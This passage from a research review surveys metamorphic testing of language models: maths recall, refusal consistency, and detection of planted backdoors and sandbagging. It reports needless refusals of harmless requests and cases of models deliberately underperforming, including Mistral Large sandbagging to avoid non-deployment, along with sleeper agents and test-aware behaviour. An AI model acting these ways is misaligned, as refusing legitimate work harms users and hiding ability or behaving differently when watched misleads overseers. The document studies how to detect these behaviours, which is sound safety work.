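The simple changes test whether a model depends on the particular problem it may have seen. MATH's split into training and test problems provides a control, since developers are more likely to have trained a model on the training problems. Accuracy should fall on both sets if a change makes the problems slightly harder, but mainly on the training set if the model had memorised answers.

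| Model | Training problems, original | Training problems, simple change | Test problems, original | Test problems, simple change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | 32% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| o1-mini | 94% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

MetaMath 13B, a small maths model, solved 53 of the 164 training problems in their original form but only 12 after the simple change. On the 115 test problems, its number of correct answers rose from 6 to 9. Harder arithmetic or random errors are unlikely to explain this difference, so it is the clearest sign of recall in the study. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost about five points in both groups, so recall of training problems does not explain its decline. The o1-mini model showed no clear decline in either group.

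The hard changes don't isolate recall in the same way, because a model has to notice that the old method no longer works and then carry out a harder one. Accuracy would fall even if the model had never seen the original problem. The same caution applies to *RIDE* (2025), which deliberately makes problems harder and reports lower scores for models including GPT-5.

Huang and colleagues therefore also looked at how the models went wrong. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The chance that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. The hard version puts the presenters in order and requires the first to sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that all three must sit together, overlooked the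 order and answered 1/12. In 20 further attempts, it was right half the time, and about three of its ten wrong answers came from this mistake.

The model had worked through the new problem and reduced it to the old one, though giving the old answer might look like recitation. Huang and colleagues compared full responses and found only one pair of problems for which a model gave identical responses. They suggest that models memorise techniques and apply them without checking that they fit. After inspecting 20 errors, they attribute about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, though these are rough figures from a small sample. If they are right, the boundary between regimes may lie between familiar and unfamiliar methods rather than between recalling an answer and calculating one.

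The researchers also made problems familiar on purpose by putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly all the models on problems with simple changes. On problems with hard changes, it corrected some answers but made others wrong, and most models gained less than five points overall. Since the question was the same with and without the example, the newly wrong answers suggest that a familiar solution can lead a model to use the wrong method.

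*ReverseMath* (2026) instead reverses the direction of the reasoning by hiding one of the numbers in a problem and supplying the original answer. The pencil problem would become "Maya buys some boxes of 12 pencils, gives her brother 15 pencils and has 57 left. How many boxes did she buy?" The correct answer, 6, is known in advance. But working backwards requires a different method, so a failure here could have the same alternative explanation as a failure on a hard change.

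### Scoring that makes models look unstable

A model can also appear to change its answer when only the scoring has gone wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions with 12 different sets of instructions. The instructions varied in, for example, whether the answer options had letters or numbers. Only the instructions changed, so the experiment tests prompt format and not whether a model recognises a reworded problem.

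On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions. The scoring method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options. With this method, the standard deviation across the 12 prompts was 28 percentage points, but it was only 0.5 points when another language model judged the written answers. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the sensitivity to prompts in earlier studies came from the scoring. On MATH, fixed rules that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave results about as stable as those from a language model judge.

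Individual questions still showed some sensitivity to the prompt. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each of six test sets. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12. For the other 27%, whether the answer was correct depended on the prompt. A small effect could produce this result. If each prompt independently had a 2.6% chance of changing whether an answer was correct, about 27% of questions would show at least one change. Average accuracy can stay almost constant when some answers get better and others get worse, so a tester looking for a hidden switch should compare answers question by question.

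### Tests on newer models

More recent results suggest that ordinary wording changes seldom matter to strong models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rewritten in 13 ways that kept the numbers and answers the same. Some rewrites inserted "not not" before words or replaced terms with invented labels. Others reversed the text or arranged its letters in a grid, with instructions for decoding it. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of which now have newer versions, and by about half for some smaller open models.

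All the models did relatively well on problems with replaced words. The open models' scores fell most when the rewrite scrambled letters, but unscrambling is an extra task, like translating symbols into digits in the addition tests by Yan and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of one year's problems when the text ran back and forth across a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down. The vertical text may be harder to decode, and it may also be harder to recognise, since every other line of the horizontal version reads normally.

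Claude Opus 4.6 had an average decline of 52%, mainly because it refused many of the scrambled problems. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attacks. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal these refusals, just as it didn't reveal that some models had stopped listing moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) studied small and medium-sized reasoning models for a competition on predicting which correct answers would survive a rewrite. In a sample of only seven olympiad problems, surface changes such as rewording were decisive in at most 10% of cases. The most common decisive change, at 43%, was a new premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, so the right response was to report that no solution existed.

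In a separate test with 164 altered problems, the model Skywork-OR1-Math-7B did not point out the contradiction in any of 274 responses and gave the original answer in 44% of them. This suggests recall, though the model could also have reached the original answer by working through the problem without using the new premise.

Ishraq and colleagues then examined familiarity directly by measuring how predictable a problem's text was to the model. The small model Qwen3.5-4B detected contradictions less often in familiar problems, as the recall hypothesis predicts, but the correlation was only 0.26. Among problems of similar length, it fell to 0.14 and was not distinguishable from zero. Familiar problems were also more fragile in the competition's own data but less fragile in a set of MATH problems, so familiarity does not reliably predict fragility.

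### Controls for the pencil problem

If a model answers the original pencil problem correctly but gets a changed version wrong, the cause could be recall of the original, harder arithmetic, a change of meaning, faulty scoring or randomness.

Running both versions repeatedly, as in statistical metamorphic testing, controls for randomness. A person or a reliable judge should read the answers to rule out faulty scoring. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the last number in a response as the answer. A model given the irrelevant sentence might correctly reply "57 pencils, including the 4 short ones", and this rule would record the answer as 4.

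To check the meaning, several people can solve the changed version without seeing the original. If some of them subtract the four short pencils, the tester should discard the sentence that mentions them. Harder arithmetic is a problem mainly for the version with new numbers, since 36 × 48 − 159 is harder than 6 × 12 − 15. The tester can avoid this by having the model write code or by choosing numbers that need the same steps. For instance, changing only the 15 to 16 should lower the answer from 57 to 56.

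To test for recall, the tester needs a comparison problem that the model can't have seen, such as a newly written one about a baker and trays of rolls, with the same structure and numbers of similar size. The tester makes the same changes to both problems. If the model's accuracy falls from 98% to 80% on the pencil problem but stays at 80% on the baker problem, the changes themselves didn't make the problems harder, so the model must have had an advantage on the familiar text. A single problem of each kind could be unusual, so a real test would need many.

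Even this advantage need not come from a separate procedure, because the model might calculate in both cases and make fewer mistakes with text it has often seen. The wrong answers can help distinguish the two explanations. If the model still answers 57 after the 15 becomes 16, it may have recalled the old answer. It may instead have misread the number, but then it should make the same kind of mistake about as often with the baker problem.

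*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a similar design. It selects problems that a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, then either paraphrases them or slightly changes one number in each. Leaving out the written reasoning is useful because it gives the model less chance to correct a remembered answer by calculating.

Without such a restriction, a strong model could recall 57 for the original problem and calculate 56 for the altered one. Recent models' high scores on reworded problems therefore don't show how they solved the originals.

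## Experiments on refusal

Chatbots certainly switch between answering and refusing, because developers train them to answer most requests and decline harmful ones, whereas a switch between recalling and calculating in maths is only a hypothesis. Developers also publish documents that describe which requests a model should decline, so a tester can check whether the actual boundary between answering and refusing matches the stated policy.

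A model's switch from helping to refusing is usually visible in its reply, but the reason for it may not be. The model might refuse one request because it correctly recognised a danger and another because of a single alarming word, and the two replies could be identical.

### Relations for refusal

Let d(x) be the model's decision on a request x, either "answer" or "decline". If T rewords or translates a request without changing its meaning, then d(T(x)) should equal d(x). *MrGuard* (2025), a paper on software that screens requests in several languages, measures this as the share of parallel prompts that receive the same safety label in both languages. A high share is not enough, because a model that declined everything would score 100%.

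The decision should also stay the same when T adds irrelevant context, such as the user's favourite colour.

Finally, a model should answer a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. A tester can turn this into a metamorphic relation by pairing the request with a version that does not sound harmful. A model that explains how to stop a Python process should also explain how to kill one, since programmers use both words for the same thing.

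### Needless refusals

*XSTest* (2023) was the first test set for needless refusals. It contains 250 safe prompts written by hand and contrasting unsafe ones. Several leading models of the time refused many of the safe prompts, which *XSTest* attributes to oversensitivity to certain words. Meta's Llama 2 called a question about blowing up a balloon "not meaningful" in one set-up but readily answered it in the other.

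*OR-Bench* (2024) automatically generated a much larger set of 80,000 prompts in ten categories. It counts a refusal as needless if a safe and plausible answer was possible. One example is a request from a shop owner who wants to know which shoplifting methods to look out for.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) screened six recent models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. The models declined 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in *XSTest*, but 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in *FalseReject*, a newer set. The low rates on *XSTest* therefore don't show that needless refusals have disappeared. Developers may have trained their models on prompts like those in *XSTest*, or the newer prompts may be closer to the border between safe and unsafe requests.

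Jordan also classified refusals by source. A separate classifier can block a request before the model answers, the model itself can decline, or a filter can block the finished reply. On a difficult subset of *OR-Bench*, the classifier caused 73.7% of the needless refusals by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A tester who recorded only whether a request got an answer would mistake the classifier's decision boundary for the model's, much as a boundary in the tokenizer can look like a change in how a model handles numbers.

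Similar classifiers screen posts on social media. In *MTTM*, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied metamorphic testing to three commercial moderation systems and two academic algorithms. They altered toxic texts in ways that left them toxic, so the software should still have flagged them. Up to 83.9% of tests exposed an error in Google's system, 82.5% in Huawei's, 51% in Baidu's and 91.2% in the academic algorithms. These are peak figures for alterations chosen because they were likely to evade moderation, so the software would probably miss far fewer ordinary posts. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) extends the approach to sound.

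A filter can miss an altered post without changing its procedure. Suppose it gives each text a toxicity score and flags everything above 0.5. If an alteration lowers a post's score from 0.53 to 0.48, the filter no longer flags the post, even though it did the same calculation both times.

### Consistency across wordings

Part of any inconsistency in refusals is random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 70,080 responses from four small models and found that 18% to 28% of prompts received both refusals and answers when only the random seed and temperature changed. This share grows with the number of runs per prompt, so it overstates how often two runs would disagree.

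Some effects of wording are much too large to be random. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) tested several phrasings of users' questions about local businesses. The phrasing that asked for a list always got an answer, but two phrasings that asked for advice or whom to trust led to refusals 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. The phrasings are not fully equivalent, though, because someone who asks which doctor to trust wants a judgement as well as names.

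The effect also depends on the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models more often refused to judge whether a text was offensive when the instructions did not insist on an answer. Under those instructions, Llama 2 7B refused 61% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 40%. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the wording of the instructions made almost no difference.

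In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) argue that a model's overall refusal rate can hide contradictory decisions. They took 2,000 harmless prompts, generated five paraphrases of each and kept about 10,000 prompts. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of them, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals counted as severely "confused", compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

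The contrast between the two models' rates of severe confusion is less dramatic than it looks. The confusion score compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model answered. It combines differences in the meaning of their words, in the probabilities the model assigns to those words and in how predictable each prompt is overall, but doesn't count contradictory decisions. A refusal counts as severely confused if its score is at least 0.75. The average score was 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, with standard deviations of 0.038 and 0.034. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 37% of Mistral's refusals and 1% of Qwen's should exceed the threshold. A modest difference in the average produces a hundredfold difference in the rate because the threshold lies just above Mistral's average.

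The test of whether paraphrases kept the same meaning was also weak. It required a similarity of at least 0.60, where 1 is identical, so some pairs may have been requests for different things.

Context that should make a request look more legitimate can make models refuse it more often. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 1,000 harmless prompts about subjects such as violence and crime. In some runs, they added that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a supreme court. Three of the models refused significantly more often with the added role, with overall increases of 2 to 20 times. Qwen 3 8B hardly ever refused in any condition.

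They then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss court judgments. Mentioning the supreme court raised the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. A legal role gives the user a good reason to ask, so a model that took it into account should refuse less often.

### Equal meaning and equal intent

One objection to all these tests is that two requests with the same meaning can come from people with different intentions. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who ask a question in neutral terms plan to misuse the answer, but 1 in 20 of those who ask it in criminal slang do. A model that answers the neutral version and declines the slang version breaks the relation, yet its policy may be sensible. However, both answers would contain the same information, so the value of treating the two versions differently depends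 on how easily people with bad intentions would switch to neutral wording.

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) show in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* how often rewording a prompt changes what the user is asking for, a simpler version of this problem that affects even careful tests. They started from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which the developers describe their models' behaviour. The cards contained 56 claims about the study's safety topics. Only 29 could be tested by prompting the model, and for 11 of these a change from refusing to answering would count as evidence against the claim.

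The researchers used software to produce 1,836 variations of 97 harmful prompts from a public test set. Both models declined more than 95% of the original prompts. In 3,417 cases, a model received a variation of a prompt it had declined. Automatic graders classified 312 of the responses to these variations (9%) as answers.

Three people then checked all 312 cases.

| Did the variation keep the harmful intent? | Cases |
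|---|---|
| Yes | 88 |
| No | 159 |
| Unclear | 47 |
| The three people did not agree | 18 |

The checkers next looked at the replies in the 135 cases marked "yes" or "unclear". They judged that 19 gave real help with the harmful request and 94 did not. So only 19 of the 312 apparent failures were genuine, about 0.6% of all cases tested, but they contradicted six of the nine claims that the prompts could test.

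In a separate sample of 150 variations, 89% kept the harmful intent, compared with only 28% of the variations that seemed to expose a failure. This gap is expected if the models work well. They refuse variations that are still harmful and answer those that have become harmless, so the harmless ones are overrepresented among the apparent failures. A tester therefore can't validate a relation on a random sample of pairs and then assume that every violation is a real failure.

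As in the tests by Cho and colleagues, repetition didn't remove the false alarms. When Moshood and colleagues sent the 312 variations four more times, the graders again recorded an answer about 80% of the time. The study would also have missed any real failure that the graders labelled as a refusal, because people checked only the cases that the graders had flagged.

To address the objection, people can judge before the test, without seeing the model's replies, whether two requests have the same intent and risk. The tester also needs to know whether the stated policy considers a user's apparent purpose. If it does, a harmless purpose should make refusal less likely, so the increase Kucherenko and colleagues found is still a fault.

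### Consistency across languages

An accurate translation normally keeps the intent of the original, so this objection applies less to comparisons between languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four older open models on 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. Llama 3.1 8B refused all of the English prompts but only 7% of the Somali ones. The gap was smallest for Gemma 2 9B, which refused 100% in English and 60% in Somali.

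*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found similar gaps in Qwen2.5-14B. The model failed to refuse 5% of harmful prompts in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

GPT-5.4-mini showed no such gaps in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), where it declined between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in nine set-ups that combined languages in different ways. The comparisons included Chinese and Spanish. Developers have far less training data for Somali and Tajik, so the result may not extend to those languages.

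The same study cautions that a lower refusal rate alone is not evidence of unsafe help. A model that doesn't understand a request in Somali may reply with something irrelevant, which is neither a refusal nor an answer. Someone who knows the language has to read the replies to find out whether the model has switched from refusing to helping.

### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers have also looked for the source of refusals in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A direction is a pattern in these numbers whose strength varies between prompts. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) identified one direction in each chat model they studied that largely controlled whether the model refused. Strengthening this direction made the models refuse even harmless requests.

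This finding suggests a simple explanation for inconsistent decisions. If a model declines when a single internal score passes a threshold, two wordings with nearly the same score can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The model would then have used the same procedure for both, as the moderation filter does.

However, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found several directions that control refusal independently of one another, as well as families of directions spanning up to five dimensions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they conclude that several distinct mechanisms produce refusals.

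Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. When a model refused a harmless request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmless requests, but its activations at the end of the full prompt, which includes formatting added after the request, resembled those for other refused requests. A model can therefore represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. *HARC* (2026) also reports that harmfulness and refusal are separable.

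To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions had different effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm. When they strengthened the harmfulness direction, the model's answer changed from no to yes. When they strengthened the refusal direction, it generally still answered no. A commenter on a forum post about the work objected that this test doesn't show that the refusal direction produces true refusals, because answering "no" differs from declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name describes what the direction does, and that the direction may work at a shallow level by making words of refusal more likely.

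Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) asked in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* whether needless refusals differ internally from warranted ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, warranted refusals shared one direction whatever the task. Needless refusals had a different direction for each task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and on average these directions overlapped only partly with the shared one. At one layer the similarity was 0.41, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means nothing in common. This is the most direct evidence that a model may decline harmless requests in a different way from harmful ones. However, it comes from one small model, and the two groups of prompts also differed in wording and sources.

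Different directions may still reflect the same procedure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests and of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, yet strengthening any of them increased refusals in nearly the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model declined, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information.

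Suppose a model answers one wording of a harmless request and declines another. If its internal estimate of harm rose with the second wording, the model may have used the same procedure both times and misjudged the second wording. If the estimate stayed low but the refusal signal rose, something other than perceived harm caused the refusal, which makes a different procedure more plausible. Because the replies would look the same in either case, a tester would need to measure both signals for both wordings to tell these explanations apart.

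The internal evidence suggests that a weak signal partly explains the language gaps. In Ivanova's study, harmful and harmless prompts were much more clearly separated in English than in Belarusian, and hardly separated at all in Bashkir and Tajik. The same procedure would make many more mistakes in a language where it could barely tell the two groups apart. But when Ivanova strengthened the English refusal direction, the share of harmful prompts that the model didn't refuse fell to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. A weak signal may therefore not be the whole explanation, because the English direction also has less control over the decision in those two languages.

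### Worse help without a refusal

A model could also accept a request and do the work badly without mentioning it. Possible cases include writing worse code when a prompt contains politically sensitive words and deliberately underperforming on tests. A yes-or-no refusal label would record all of these as answers.

Existing studies detect part of the problem. *PowerBench* (2026) compares refusals across similar requests and counts a reply as a refusal unless it gives significant help towards the user's goal. In the study by Moshood and colleagues, the automatic graders had counted the 94 replies without real help as answers. Those requests were mostly harmful, so the developers wanted unhelpful replies. The same behaviour on a harmless request would be a fault. Neither method would detect a reply that was useful but noticeably worse than usual.

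To catch this, a tester can compare the quality of the work. Let q(x) be the average quality of the replies to a request x, and let T change the topic to a sensitive one while leaving the work the same. A suitable relation is

q(T(x)) ≥ q(x) − ε, unless the reply states that it is limited

where ε is a small tolerance. The exception matters because a policy may allow partial help, and a limit that the model admits to is not hidden.

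For example, the tester could ask for summaries of two witness statements, one about a lost parcel and one about a burglary. The statements have the same length and structure, and each contains ten facts that a summary should include. If summaries of the parcel statement include nine facts on average and summaries of the burglary statement include six, with no explanation, the relation fails.

The burglary statement might still be harder to summarise. To check this, the tester can have people summarise both statements, or move the burglary to an unrelated sentence and see whether summary quality still falls. The grader should work from a list of facts and not know what the test is for.

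Small drops in the pass rate take many tests to detect. If each reply either passes or fails, the earlier formula for comparing two groups gives about 200 replies per group to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, and about 3,800 per group for a fall from 90% to 88%.

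## Models with a known hidden condition

In the experiments on numbers, wording and refusal, researchers didn't know beforehand where a model's procedure changed, or whether it changed at all, so they could count failed relations but not the changes they had missed. Researchers can instead train or instruct a model to behave differently under a condition they choose, then test a detection method on it. Because they know which inputs meet the condition, they can count misses as well as false alarms.

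### Backdoors in image classifiers

A backdoor is a planted pattern that makes an image classifier give the same label to every picture containing it. Anyone who supplies the training data or the finished classifier can plant one without telling the user. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) planted one in a classifier for handwritten digits by altering 600 training images. The classifier then labeled 99.86% of digits with the pattern as a 7. Its accuracy on ordinary digits was 98.86%, slightly better than the 98.62% of the same network without a backdoor, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

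STRIP checks each incoming image by making 100 copies and blending each copy with a different clean image. When Gao and colleagues blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the classifier's answers varied. When they blended a marked 8 with the same four digits, it answered 7 every time. STRIP measures this with the average entropy of the classifier's predictions:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

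Here N is the number of blends and yₙᵢ is the probability that the classifier assigns to label i for blend n. H is close to 0 when, for every blend, the classifier assigns one label a probability close to 1. STRIP flags the image if H falls below a threshold.

Most metamorphic tests raise an alarm when a relation fails, but this one raises an alarm when a relation holds more consistently than it should. Overlaying another picture on an image should affect its label, much as removing the keywords from a text should change a language model's answer. The formula measures how confident the classifier is about each blend, not whether the labels agree, so a clean image would also score close to 0 if the classifier confidently read each of its blends, but as different digits.

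The user has no marked images to learn from, so Gao and colleagues set the threshold using clean ones. Clean digit images had an average H of 0.196, and the researchers chose a threshold of 0.026 so that only about 1% of them would fall below it. At this threshold, STRIP missed 1.85% of the marked digits. It missed none with a second pattern or in tests on photographs of objects and traffic signs.

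A false-alarm rate of 1% can still be a problem if backdoor inputs are rare. If 1 in 10,000 images carries the pattern, a million images will include 100 that carry it. STRIP will flag nearly all of those and about 10,000 clean images, so about 99% of its alarms will be false.

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler transformation that requires only the classifier's labels, not its probabilities. It multiplies an image's pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping them at the maximum. The image's score is the share of these five copies that get the same label as the original, so four matching copies give a score of 0.8. A clean picture gradually washes out and its label tends to change, whereas a marked picture tends to keep its label. SCALE-UP therefore flags images that score above a threshold.

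Some kinds of clean image also keep their labels when brightened, which causes false alarms. Guo and colleagues reduce these by comparing each score with the scores of 100 clean images from the same class.

The reported results are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a randomly chosen marked image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On small colour photographs with six kinds of backdoor, SCALE-UP averaged 0.933 and STRIP 0.758. STRIP did slightly better on the oldest kind (0.989 against 0.971), but scored 0.475 and 0.498 on two newer kinds that don't use a small fixed patch. STRIP's low miss rates therefore hold for the backdoors it was designed to catch, but are weak evidence of how well it detects others.

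Other researchers have found similar limits. *MISA* (2021) describes backdoored classifiers for which the STRIP scores of clean and marked images overlap too much for any threshold to separate them. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports another backdoor that STRIP failed to detect, though the test used only 20 images. Guo and colleagues designed a backdoor specifically to defeat SCALE-UP, and it lowered SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467, although adding a little random noise to the image often stopped that backdoor from working.

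Detecting a backdoor also does not show that the model has a second procedure. Like the moderation filter with its single toxicity score, a classifier could make the same calculation for every image and give the planted pattern a very large weight.

### Adding noise to a model

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues also planted hidden conditions in language models, building "sleeper agents" that behave well until a particular cue appears in the prompt. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, notes that this behaviour survived common kinds of safety training. A tester who knows the cue can expose the behaviour with a single crossing pair, one prompt with the cue and one without, but a tester who doesn't know it can only include it by chance. Gao and colleagues suggest a version of STRIP for text that would replace random words and look for an answer that never changes,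 but their experiments cover only images.

Other planted conditions hide an ability. A password-locked model performs badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers use such models to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Unlike a refusal, a wrong answer doesn't reveal that the model is holding back.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, test for this with a relation that concerns the model itself. If s(θ) is the score of a model with weights θ, and ε is random noise, then

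s(θ + ε) ≤ s(θ) + a small tolerance

Damaging a model with random noise should rarely make it much better. But if something in the model is holding its score down, the noise may disrupt that before it destroys the underlying ability.

The researchers added noise at strengths from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, using five sets of random numbers. They divided the best score at any strength by the score without noise. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the model was underperforming. The table gives some of their results. The first three models had instructions to do badly, the fourth was password-locked, and the last had only an incentive to do badly.

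| Model and test | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral 7B, school science | 1.07 | 2.44 |
| Phi-3 medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, maths | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, maths | 1.08 | 1.52 |

A simple classifier using only these ratios could tell normal from underperforming models with 96.2% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

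The largest ratio, 10.29 for Phi-3 medium, is less impressive than it looks because the model's score without noise was so low. No score can exceed 100%, so that score must have been below 10%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so noise that merely made the answers random would have more than doubled the score. A score this far below guessing is also suspicious, because a model has to recognise the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

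The Mistral Large result is the most relevant to hidden conditions, because nobody told the model to do badly. While looking through files, it found a note saying that developers would not deploy a model that did too well at maths. It solved about two-thirds of 30 problems, but two of the noisy versions solved all 30. If noise had only changed which problems the model solved, with a two-thirds chance of solving each, the probability of a perfect score would have been (2/3)³⁰, or about 1 in 190,000, and 500 attempts would have had about a 0.3% chance of producing one. However, Mistral Large had written in its reasoning that it would answer incorrectly to stay below the limit, so someone reading that reasoning could have detected the deliberate underperformance without adding noise.

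### An auditing game

The noise test did much worse on models that researchers had trained to be hard to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless given a password. Some of the models also had odd but harmless habits. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tasks. After 160 hours, it had classified only one model correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three that weren't underperforming. When the rules also allowed it to train the models, it classified two correctly.

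Taylor and colleagues tried the noise test after the game. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.038 where they did not, with standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076. The difference is statistically significant, but if both sets of ratios follow bell curves, a ratio from an underperforming case would be higher than one from a normal case only about 66% of the time. This corresponds to an AUROC of 0.66, well below what SCALE-UP achieves on most backdoors. For models that had only been told to do badly, the ratio was typically around 2.

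The second team also tested each model by training it on one correct solution. This restored the full performance of both underperforming models on the task in question, though the team ran out of time to try it on the one task where the second model was holding back. But the same training raised a harmless model's score on a hard science test by 10 percentage points. Many models can do somewhat better than they normally do, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it.

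In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Fabien Roger, who also worked on the original noise study, found noise "surprisingly ineffective" in one experiment with a password-locked model. Researchers still use noise as a baseline, for instance in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports better results from changing selected activations in eleven password-locked models. That method targets the mechanism that hides the ability, while noise also damages the rest of the model.

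### Answers that are too stable or too variable

The noise test requires access to a model's weights. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for signs of underperformance in the answers alone. Cacioli gave three small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, then moved the options to new positions. Only Llama 3 8B clearly followed the instruction to do badly, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%.

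When underperforming, Llama chose option E 51.2% of the time. After the options were reordered so that E stood for something different in every question, it still chose E 49.9% of the time. As with STRIP, the suspicious sign is a result that stays the same when it should change.

Only the overall pattern was stable. Llama gave the same letter before and after the move for just 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold that Cacioli had set in advance as evidence that position determined the answer. Two unrelated sets of answers with these overall frequencies would agree about 31% of the time. The content of the options also mattered. When the correct answer was in position E, Llama chose it 72.1% of the time, much more often than it chose E overall. Llama therefore probably combined a preference for certain positions with some knowledge of the answers.

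In *Same Question, Different Lies*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues look for the opposite sign, inconsistent answers. They reason that a model that can't answer a question will make much the same errors however the question is worded, while a model feigning ignorance has to choose a wrong answer each time and will be less consistent. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, this kind of test detected 67% of underperformance with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

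These two signs can conflict. Llama's preference for E would make its answers look more consistent by letter but less consistent by content. A tester needs to know how the same model behaves when it is trying to answer correctly before calling either pattern suspicious.

*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations to detect deception. They caught 89% of underperformance when the data came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when the honest and underperforming answers came from the same model, because they had learned to tell the models apart. A planted condition lets researchers count hits, but the count is misleading if the planted and clean cases also differ in some other way.

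### Prompts that look like tests

One hidden condition that particularly worries safety researchers is whether a model thinks it is being tested. The corresponding invariance relation is that a model should behave the same way on two prompts that ask for the same thing, even if only one looks like part of a test.

*Playing Dumb* tries this with biosecurity questions, each written once as a formal exam question and once as a casual user would ask it. When models were instructed to underperform on evaluations, their accuracy differed by more than 50% between the two styles. Such pairs can therefore expose a planted condition, but the experiment doesn't show that models behave this way without instructions. A casual question may also be easier or harder than a formal one, so a tester should first measure how style affects accuracy in a model with no incentive to underperform.

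Santos-Grueiro calls testing and real use two "regimes", whether or not the model uses different procedures in them, and sets a limit on how much behaviour can differ between them. Let R be the setting, test or real use, and let Z be everything the model sees. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. If the harm from any action lies between 0 and B, the difference Δ in average harm between the two settings satisfies

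Δ ≤ B √(2 I(Z; R))

The argument starts from the fact that the model's actions can't contain more information about the setting than the model received. If they contain little, their distributions in the two settings must be similar, and so the average harm must be similar too. The appendix gives a limit twice as large and attributes the factor of 2 to a difference in conventions.

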